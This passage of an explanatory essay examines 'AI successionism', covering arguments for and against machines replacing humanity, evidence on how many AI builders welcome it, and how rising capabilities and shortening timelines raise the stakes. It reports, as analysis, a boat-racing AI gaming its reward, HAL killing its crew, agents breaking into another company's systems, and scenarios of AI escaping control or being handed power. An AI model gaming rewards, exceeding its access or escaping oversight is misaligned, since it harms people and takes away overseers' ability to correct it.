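If Minsky is right that people can survive replacing their brains a part at a time, the resulting machines would be us rather than our descendants. We could be glad of the change as long as we still existed afterwards, like a patient who recovers from an illness. People change a great deal without ceasing to exist. Rubin points out that a man of 45 is not the "I" he was at 16, although he uses this against Moravec. It is hard to say how much change a person can survive, but de Garis's baby with the grain of artificial brain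 in its head is surely past the limit.

### Pride in the design

Sutton's argument from design is the weakest of the five claims to kinship. Designing a landmine doesn't make someone its parent. But designers are more responsible for what they make than parents are for their children, because parents don't choose their child's motives. Designers who can't be sure what motives they have produced therefore owe other people the off switch that Sutton questioned.

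Designers would have a parent's reasons to be glad if they managed to build machines that cared about us and shared some of our values. Machines would not have these traits just because humans designed them. Rubin suggests that "prey" is a more likely label than "parent" for an evolutionary predecessor that has lost the competition. He argues that humans developed moral limits that suit their own biological nature, and that beings with a different nature may not find those limits compelling.

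### The gravel sorter and the archive

Suppose the last humans choose to have no children, die peacefully of old age, and leave behind one of two machines.

One possible machine successor is conscious but shares none of our values. It takes intense pleasure in sorting gravel by size on one planet after another, and it has recycled our libraries to make more sorting equipment. Another has no experiences, but it keeps a perfect copy of every book we wrote and plays Beethoven's Ninth every evening in an empty hall.

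The archive has the better claim to be our heir on most of the grounds in the table. It carries our culture, we designed it, and it may have learned everything it knows from our writing. But parents are glad for their child's sake, and nothing that happens to the archive is good or bad for it. Good would have put the value of its world at zero. The gravel sorter is happy, which should please anyone who cares about happiness wherever it occurs. But it gives them no more reason to feel proud than news of happy animals in another galaxy would, and they should be about as pleased by it.

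If the gravel sorter became curious, or started to miss having company, it would begin to seem like a relative. If one conscious reader moved into the archive, the whole collection would have a point again. We could be glad as parents are only if our successors were conscious and had received something from us. Machines could inherit our culture, and be designed and trained by us, without being conscious. Uploaded and rebuilt people come closer, if they are conscious.

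We might not know whether the machines we left behind had feelings. Human writing is full of people describing their feelings, so a machine trained on it will probably describe feelings whether or not it has any. The same training that makes a machine seem most like our child therefore makes its reports of feelings nearly useless as evidence.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, hopes that any successors would be not only conscious but also distinct individuals who care about art, science and philosophy. He thinks music may be a side effect of how human brains happen to work, and that ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove it.

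Even among successors that met all these conditions, Alexander would be most willing to accept those that did not want to replace us by force. He imagines that an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and that we have found a trick that would defeat it. The aliens are conscious and have hopes and dreams like ours, but Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He thinks this is because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. Hanson could object that AIs, unlike the aliens, would be our descendants, but people have a right to defend themselves against their own children too.

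### Extending us or displacing us

In October 2026 Torres argued that the debate about "AI successionism" distracts from a larger one. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of successor. Transformed human beings, with radical enhancements or uploaded minds, would extend us, while separate AIs built from scratch would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres expects people in Silicon Valley to argue more and more about which kind is better, and thinks that both would end the human species.

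Torres sees two steps in such plans. People create or become a new posthuman species, and then that species replaces humanity. Someone can accept the new species and still want ordinary humans to live alongside it, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers this view totally implausible, because biological people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted for something else.

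The posthumans might look after us for the same reasons that people look after elderly relatives, pets and national parks. Doing so would take few of their resources, because the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Torres's argument shows that ordinary humans would live at the posthumans' mercy. That is bad enough, and humans have wiped out many species that were merely in the way. But the argument doesn't show that the posthumans would do the same to us.

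Torres's claim that both kinds of successor end the species also covers two very different events. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct whether everyone alive chose to be uploaded and survived it or the displacers killed us all, but in the first case nobody would have died. Anyone who values the species for itself should mind both. Most people care about the individuals, so to them it matters more who agreed to the change and who lived through it. But if an upload isn't the same person, and the procedure destroys the brain, then the first case is a mass suicide.

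### Altman's merger

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued that humans should merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant are going to have conflict, so we should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He thought a merge was probably our best-case scenario. Without one, he wrote, we might become the bootloader for digital intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". The merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot.

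Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, recalls that Altman had described a "full-on-crazy version" of the merge to The New Yorker the year before, in which we upload our brains into the cloud. "I'd love that," he said. He has signed up to have a company called Nectome preserve his brain for uploading. Torres contrasts this with Altman's statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". But Altman had offered the merge as the alternative to replacement, so he could sincerely hold both views.

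By November 2026 Altman was talking mainly about control. He called handing it to AI a "terrible idea" in an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as those abilities grow. The proposal could therefore allow people to merge with AI. If brain implants count as growth in human ability, people who had them would raise the limit on AI for everyone, and those who declined might have little in common with the people in control.

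Alexander doubts that merging with machines would work. He points out that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects a similar period for AI in general, and thinks it will end before anyone can merge with a machine.

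Altman's examples of a merger raise another problem. A person who befriends a chatbot remains separate from it, and the chatbot can keep getting smarter until the friendship is on its terms. That form of merger doesn't remove the conflict that worried Altman. Uploading everyone might remove it, but would leave no biological humans. An intermediate form of merger may end the rivalry and preserve biological humans, but Altman's essay doesn't describe one.

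### Whether anyone may refuse

Opposing every form of succession, even to conscious, kindly machines that would take over only if invited, is harder to justify than it looks. If the reason is a human trait such as the ability to love, then a machine with that trait would also qualify as a successor. If the reason is simply that humans are our own kind, then machines could prefer their own kind with equal right, and it seems the stronger side would get its way.

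People who think it doesn't matter whose life is good can take the argument further. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for humans and AIs, describes the argument that the resources supporting one human life could support many contented digital minds, so a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should apparently replace us. The total could be greater even with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives were barely worth living. *Eigenism* avoids this conclusion by giving the most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. This would protect us from being replaced by large numbers of near-identical minds, but an ordinary person would count for less than a sufficiently original machine.

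Another reply is that value is always value to someone, and no one experiences the total value in a world. On this view, a world of machines can be better than ours only if it is better for someone. It can't be better for us if we are dead, and machines that are never built don't lose anything.

This is a good answer to anyone who asks us to make way for the universe's sake, and it rules out the archive, since nobody would be there to value it. It works less well against conscious machines that already exist, because each of them would be someone. Having no duty to step aside also doesn't justify refusing ever to share the world. A tenant can stay in a flat without proving that he makes better use of it than the next applicant would, but his right to stay isn't reason enough to keep everyone else out of the building.

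The same reply allows for a kind of succession that few of its advocates discuss. Suppose a childless woman in 2090 freely leaves her house and unfinished research to a conscious machine that she has worked beside for forty years and is fond of. Whatever the machine had inherited from humanity in general, it would be her heir in the way that an adopted child is, and it is hard to say what she would be doing wrong. Her neighbours would have grounds for complaint only if so many people did the same that their own children no longer had a say in how the world was run.

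## How common the view is among people who build AI

Nobody knows how many of the people who build AI would welcome AI replacing humanity, because no representative survey seems to have asked them. Several journalists and colleagues have met people who would, including some at frontier labs. Most of these observers think such people are a small minority. The percentages people cite come from one researcher's impressions.

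### Drinks after the symposium

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. He had hosted a similar one in a San Francisco mansion that June, according to Torres. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the New York meeting drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help to shape US policy on AI.

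Faggella argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine. But a torch can light another without going out, so his image supports building conscious machines alongside us. He would need a further reason to think that we should then make way for them, such as that we would use up what they need.

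The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for AI as a tool that helps humans flourish, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, the audience's reaction is weak evidence of what people elsewhere think.

Samuel then joined a couple of dozen guests for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher at one of the major AI companies did not mind if no one made it through. He said AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them, and "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it." His argument does not require the AIs to be conscious, so it would apply equally to an archive of recorded music.

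His remark is good evidence that at least one person at a major lab accepts human extinction. Samuel goes further, saying the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list doesn't show that, since Carson came to disagree, Samuel came to report, and some of the lab staff may have come out of curiosity. Even on the balcony, not everyone called themselves a successionist.

### What other witnesses heard

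Jaron Lanier told Price that the believers were few but influential. He sounded more alarmed in another interview, quoted by Torres, where he said he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. He said some of them don't want a "bio baby" because a child might attach them to the biological world. In the extracts on Slashdot, he adds that they attribute other people's preference for humans to a "mind virus". Both of his estimates can be right, since someone in the right social circles could meet dozens of believers in a field of many thousands.

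The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier labs at length and off the record, does not think the view is common inside the labs. But in June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about two influential men who worried her. One had complained at a conference workshop that everyone was afraid for humans, when he was more afraid that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. The other said on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Both remarks came up in casual conversation, and Sun describes the men only as prominent in the AI community, so they may not work at a lab.

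Sun asked the researchers she interviewed what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them had no idea. They expected AI to destroy a great many jobs within a few years and told her it was a scary time. These researchers expect a large step towards human obsolescence, but they don't sound pleased about it.

People who build AI can accept succession without welcoming it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option. His greatest fear was that everyone might die.

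Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, also heard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She thinks this view is neither popular nor common, but she found a milder one, which she calls "handoverism", alarmingly common. People who hold it welcome succession by AI but not extinction, since they want humanity to survive and entrust its future to a benevolent AI. She thinks Scott Alexander leans that way, as long as people are first satisfied that the AI is fully aligned.

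How many people hold the view therefore depends heavily on which outcome is meant. Few seem to welcome extinction, and more seem to welcome a gentle handover. Torres would also count people who want to turn themselves into posthumans, and thinks this is the usual view in Silicon Valley. A writer can accurately report a very large number by counting all three groups, or call the view fringe by counting only the first.

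Other people in the industry talk about extinction as a disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board that September while saying he shared the fear that AI might start improving itself very fast. On the same day, Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that a researcher had quit Anthropic because the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes". Christiano spoke under his own name, while Samuel's lab researcher, Sun's two men and Teslo's lab builder all spoke anonymously.

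### Hendrycks and the utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that utilitarians at AI companies, including many who would never call themselves successionists, pose a greater danger than people who openly welcome humanity's replacement.

His argument starts from the utilitarian case for replacing people with digital minds, whose happiness would count as much as ours. The case is stronger still if the same amount of electricity produces more happiness in an AI than in a person. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into pleasure this efficiently a "utility monster". Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary", and discussed a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

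Hendrycks compares the human share to life in a terrarium. The share would still be large, since 0.01% of the Sun's output alone is about 200,000 times all the sunlight the Earth now receives. People would have less reason to fear poverty than to fear losing their share to whoever held the other 99.99%.

Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian at a lab might think this would deprive the future of an immense amount of happiness, and might release AIs able to take control, accepting some risk that humanity would die out. Because the argument is about how people would behave under pressure, a survey of how many now welcome succession would neither confirm nor refute it.

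How common the view is depends on how many people at the labs are utilitarians, and how firmly. Hendrycks says a large fraction are, or lean that way, but his evidence is mostly about who knows whom. Many people who shape AI models come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on its models' personality, was once married to Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

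These connections show that the movement has reached the top of a frontier lab. They don't show how anyone there would respond to a vote to keep humans in charge, and a former marriage doesn't reveal a person's moral theory. The two writers whom Hendrycks quotes as open to AI rule, Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson, have both worked at a think tank but, by his account, not at a lab. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human dictator.

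The argument also requires machines that can feel. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 67% of 254 AI researchers believed sentient AI capable of suffering could someday exist. The other third can't hold the utilitarian version of the view, though they could still welcome the machines for their intelligence, as Verdon's movement does. Many people who think such machines are possible will doubt that the machines would be happy.

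Effective altruists made a similar point when they discussed the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on their forum. One of them wrote that the movement was almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian might favour human survival because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer, or may build a bad future. This is a good reply as long as nobody knows whether the machines would be happy. It would fail if a utilitarian became confident that they would be, which is the situation Hendrycks describes.

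The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation. Impartial morality also required slave owners to free their slaves, the commenter argued, and they would have disliked that too. It's true that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute it. But slave owners only had to give up something they had no right to, whereas the people AIs replaced would have to give up their lives.

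Another participant argued that even a convinced successionist should want to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's well-being. Someone replied that an AI told to maximise its own well-being might do so very well while killing everyone. Both could be right, but a successionist who accepts the first argument has a strong reason to work on safety, and colleagues would have trouble telling that person from anyone else on the safety team.

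### Where "5 to 10 percent" comes from

People often claim in online arguments that 5 to 10 percent of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement. The figure seems to go back to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2024, he wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

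If he had spoken to 300 people, 1% would be three people and 10% would be thirty, and he would surely remember which was closer. The width of his range presumably reflects doubt about how closely the people he talks to resemble everyone else. If he had picked the 300 at random and asked them all the same question, and 15 had said yes, the true share would very probably lie between 3% and 8%, so the number of conversations isn't the weakness of his estimate.

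Critch also defines "successionism" broadly, as foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that. He includes people who see AI systems as humanity's children, people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, people who have fallen in love with a chatbot, and people who hate humanity for what it has done to the environment. He also includes people who put their own goals first, like tobacco companies that get rich by making people ill. People in this last group don't welcome extinction. Critch has a good reason to group them all together, because he thinks they could all help build an economy that no longer needs humans, but his percentage covers many more people than those who share Moravec's pride.

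Hendrycks attributes two further estimates to Critch. One is that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that we should embrace that and go extinct, as most species do. The other is that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior and the universe better without us. Together the groups make up between 10% and 15%, depending on how much they overlap, and the upper figure is above the top of Critch's 2024 range. Hendrycks treats the 10% as utilitarians, but someone who doesn't care about total happiness could also call machines morally superior if they thought machines would lie less and keep their promises better than we do.

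A second "5 percent" adds to the confusion. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that people misread such medians. The figure means that the researcher in the middle sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, not that one researcher in twenty expects it or would welcome it.

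### Questions near the right one

The AI Impacts question about extinction cannot distinguish Sutton's view from Hendrycks's, because two people can give extinction the same probability and feel quite differently about it. Another question was about how good or bad the results of high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity. Sutton says that it is our choice whether to count AIs as part of humanity, so he could in good faith choose "extremely good" for a future without humans.

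Tech Brew (2025) describes a global survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that their field's work will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as good as humans at most tasks, and 24% disagreed. In the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks. The benefits respondents chose most often were wider access to education, easier jobs and better access to healthcare. People who want AI for those reasons want humans to be around to enjoy them, so the two majorities do not show that most researchers expect machines to overtake humans and look forward to it.

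Asking researchers directly might still produce poor answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Someone who has never thought about succession may answer on impulse, as de Garis's audiences may have done when he asked for a show of hands.

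### What could push the estimates up or down

Self-selection probably pushes these figures up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of a public discussion at Harvard about the danger of AI. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to come, but also mentions the change of wording and the two years of rapid progress between the two surveys. An event about worthy successors presumably also draws people who are much keener on them than researchers are.

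Anonymity can also inflate the number. Lanier, Samuel, Sun and Teslo move in overlapping circles and protect their sources, so a reader can't tell whether they have met a dozen successionists or the same three. Some of these people may also enjoy shocking a journalist, as Minsky did.

Headlines exaggerate the view further. Landymore writes that some leaders of the industry are "pretty okay with" machines subjugating, replacing or wiping out humanity, under a headline about top figures "secretly hoping" for it. Hoping for something is much stronger than being okay with it, and many more people will have seen the headline than read the article.

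Secrecy may make the view look less common than it is. In 2025 Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, wrote on X in favour of succession. Shortly afterwards he announced that he no longer worked there, because of things he had posted "relating to my stance on AI philosophy". The announcement, quoted in AI Frontiers, doesn't make clear whether xAI dismissed him or he left under pressure. Hendrycks takes the case as a sign that companies may cut ties with employees who say such things, and that others therefore keep quiet. One departure doesn't establish a policy, but employees elsewhere have probably noticed it and would be prudent to draw the same conclusion. Musk, who founded xAI, has since posted that serving as a bootloader for superintelligence might count as success for humanity, but he doesn't face the same risk of losing his job.

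Hostile coverage also gives people who hold the view a reason to hide it, so an article can convince the public that the view is everywhere while leading its holders to stop mentioning it. A journalist's impression of how common it is then depends on how much people trust her. Samuel heard the researcher on the balcony only because she had agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers.

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told an interviewer on camera that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that he agreed people should be angry with him and everyone else who develops AI, and that he explained why this needn't trouble him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin forecast human obsolescence but thought people would be right to resent it, so counting him among the successionists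 would be a mistake.

A researcher could get a much better number with an anonymous survey, and could limit self-selection as AI Impacts did. Its invitations offered money and said only that the questions were about progress in the field, so people couldn't use their views on the danger to decide whether to reply. Even so, AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* reports that 355 researchers answered one set of questions and nearly four times as many did not. The survey would have to ask separately about a handover and about extinction, and whether people would stop either one if they could. Otherwise the man on the balcony and the man who told Teslo that he saw no other option would both choose "I accept it".

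## What changed when the speakers stood close to working systems

The lab researcher who told Samuel over drinks that he was okay with human extinction holds much the same opinion that Moravec published in 1988. It could do little harm then, because nobody knew how to build machines that could replace people. How much more it matters today depends on what else has changed, and arguably very little has.

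### The case that little changed

The early figures also thought they were close. Minsky told Life in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away, and de Garis spent much of his career on what he hoped were the forerunners of artilects. They were wrong about how close they were, but that doesn't excuse the attempt. Someone who pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes to be loaded has still tried to shoot somebody. If it is wrong to work towards replacing humanity without asking people first, it was already wrong when de Garis was doing it in Kyoto in 1993.

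The people keenest on human obsolescence in the 2020s are not the ones closest to the leading models. Sutton thinks the companies are mostly on the wrong track, and Page's reported remarks date from 2015, when no machine could hold a fluent conversation. The people who build the leading models tend to sound worried. In a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid" and closed by saying that he loved humanity. His colleague Dario Amodei writes that he went into AI to raise the quality of human life.

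The labs also say they are trying to align their models. Samuel's definition of AI successionists, which Torres quotes, includes the belief that it is wrong to align AIs with human values "as most AI companies aim to do". By that definition, a company that works on alignment is working against the successionists.

But alignment rules out only a hostile takeover. Torres describes *AI 2040*, a plan by members of the AI safety community in which people first make sure the machines are trustworthy and then willingly give them all the power. Under that plan, alignment is a step toward succession. So the labs' stated aim is good evidence that they don't want machines to exterminate people, but much weaker evidence about who they expect to be in charge afterwards.

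All this suggests that working near the machines has not made people welcome succession. However, the consequences of welcoming it have changed in several ways.

### What the machines can do

Moravec's audiences had to take his forecast largely on trust, since his own robots could barely cross a room. People who hear similar forecasts now can look at test results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks they can complete by how long those tasks would take a person. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. That is an increase of at least 240-fold in about two years.

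Other tests come closer to research. In one, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were solving nearly all of the test. Anthropic also checked whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April.

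The Next Web reports that Anthropic also says Claude writes 80% of the company's code. That share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose Claude took over a quarter of a lab's research, measured in working time, and did it instantly, while everything else took as long as before. The research would then go 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what it does.

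*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing.

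In November, after getting much fuller access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The opinions of Moravec and de Garis were harmless because machines were weak, which is also METR's reason for judging the risk from the July models low, and machines are becoming more capable.

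### Money and computing power

De Garis's budget for the China-Brain Project was less than half a million dollars. Clark said the frontier labs spent tens of billions of dollars on AI training infrastructure in 2025 and would spend hundreds of billions in 2026. Even $100 billion is more than 200,000 times de Garis's budget.

Money on this scale pays for systems that someone who would like machines to take over could set free, but it also brings in investors who expect to own them. Those investors would earn nothing from a machine that ran the world for its own purposes, so a lab head who wanted to free his models would first have to persuade the shareholders. Moravec had neither shareholders to persuade nor a system to set free.

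But investors also want the next model soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" on safety. Investment therefore makes it harder for anyone to hand over control deliberately, and more likely that people lose control by accident.

### What a speaker can decide

Moravec could try to persuade his readers, but someone who runs a lab can also choose what its models learn to care about, how much to spend on safety, and when to release them. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026 and translated by Huxiu, Musk said that AI might still threaten human survival but that no individual could stop the race. He said he had joined it rather than watch from outside because taking part might let him adjust and correct the models.

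Musk doubts that humans can stay in charge. He expects a superintelligence to treat people as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which we mostly watch from a distance. His approach to alignment is therefore to train models to seek the truth and be curious about everything, rather than rely on their obedience, so that they would find human civilisation too interesting to destroy. He also warns against training a model to accept contradictory claims, citing HAL 9000, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL has orders to deliver the crew and to keep the mission's purpose from them, and kills them so that it can do both.

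A machine's curiosity about humans is doubtful protection for them. Biologists' curiosity about mice does little to protect the mice. A curious machine would have a reason to keep some humans, but perhaps only a few, and it might want to study how they behave under stress. Even the chimpanzees in the reserve depend on people who could find another use for the land.

Builders also have less control over a model's character than their position suggests. Clark says people grow these systems more than they make them. In 2016, he and Amodei published a recording of an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points by hitting targets, so instead of finishing the race it circled through the same ones repeatedly, crashing and catching fire. Clark thinks today's language models present the same problem. A successionist who wanted to leave the world to wise and happy machines could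 instead leave it to ones that pursue goals he never intended, as the boat-racing AI did. He would have much more control over when machines took over than over what they were like.

### The time left to object

Someone who read *Mind Children* in 1988 and disliked it had about forty years to do something about it. Amodei gave his readers much less time. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July, which alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco thought self-improving AI was only months away.

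Governments rarely act that fast. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 came five years after talks began, even though the negotiators knew exactly what they wanted to ban. De Garis had said that if machines improved quickly enough, there would be no time for a public quarrel. He was wrong, since the quarrel is well under way, but there may be too little time to settle it.

Amodei wants to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and studying them would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He now believes that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger, and says that "society must have a say". The forecasts could be as wrong as Minsky's were, in which case the people who objected early will have wasted some effort. But if the forecasts are right, people who wait for certainty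 may not have it until the machines already exist.

### The missing retirement

Moravec's forecast gave people several decades of retirement, in which they would tax and govern the robot companies, before any machines escaped their control.

Events have come in a different order from the one Moravec expected. Models are already helping to design the next models, while most people still have jobs and household robots are only beginning to do what he expected of them in the 1980s. If self-improvement continues to outpace other changes, control could pass to machines before people have stopped working. Voters, who were supposed to write laws for the robot companies, would then have had no practice at it, and pensions would depend on machines that nobody had taxed.

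People who look forward to a handover have mostly stopped promising the fifty-year retirement in Moravec's plan. In the version by Scott Alexander that Teslo quotes, we might simply tell an aligned, godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. This requires much more trust than Moravec's plan and leaves much less opportunity to find out whether the trust is justified. During those fifty years, people could have caught the machines in small betrayals and rewritten the rules.

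A reader in 1994 could welcome Moravec's whole forecast and still expect to spend her own life in comfortable leisure, with the unpleasant part left to her great-grandchildren. Someone who welcomes human obsolescence in 2026 may be welcoming the replacement of people who are alive now.

### From Joy's essay to the Senate

The best-known response to the earlier forecasts was *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy traces his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference. Kurzweil's new book quoted a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines. Joy found it persuasive until he saw that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*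 and thought it supported Kaczynski's argument. He called Moravec's picture of the future a textbook dystopia.

Joy feared robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves and because, unlike atomic bombs, which require rare materials and large factories, they might need only knowledge. A single mistake or malicious person could then do unlimited harm. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

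Joy wrote software and designed computer chips, and he realised that he might be making tools for building the technology that would replace our species. He said this made him "very uncomfortable". His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had studied under Minsky, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis also said he would happily take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

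Markoff (2000) reported on Joy's essay as news because Joy had broken with the industry's optimism. In an essay replying to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear reactor in every home while pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. They thought Joy, like those forecasters, had overlooked how society shapes technologies as they develop. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the technology alone. But society shaped nuclear technology partly through protests, safety regulators and treaties, which came about because many people took the pessimists seriously.

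Amodei's worries also go back to Kurzweil. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a New York Times account of him telling a friend at Princeton about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* in 2007. Joy, who was not building AI, complained that we were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes" and asked people to give up the research. Amodei chose to do the research carefully, and in 2026 he was asking for a way to slow it down.

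By 2026 the opposition had spread beyond essays. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in September 2025. An anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) lists the television host Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the book's admirers, and says Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI". METR's president told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), facts that nobody could have offered Congress in 2000.

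Most of this activity is about machines that escape control, and it would exist even if nobody had ever welcomed succession. Opposition to welcoming succession is newer and smaller. Musk's bootloader post of October 2026 drew 5.6 million views, and *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the replies. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller concluded that Musk's endgame was finally clear, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus was terrified that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, asked one of Musk's defenders whether he agreed that we were building a successor species.

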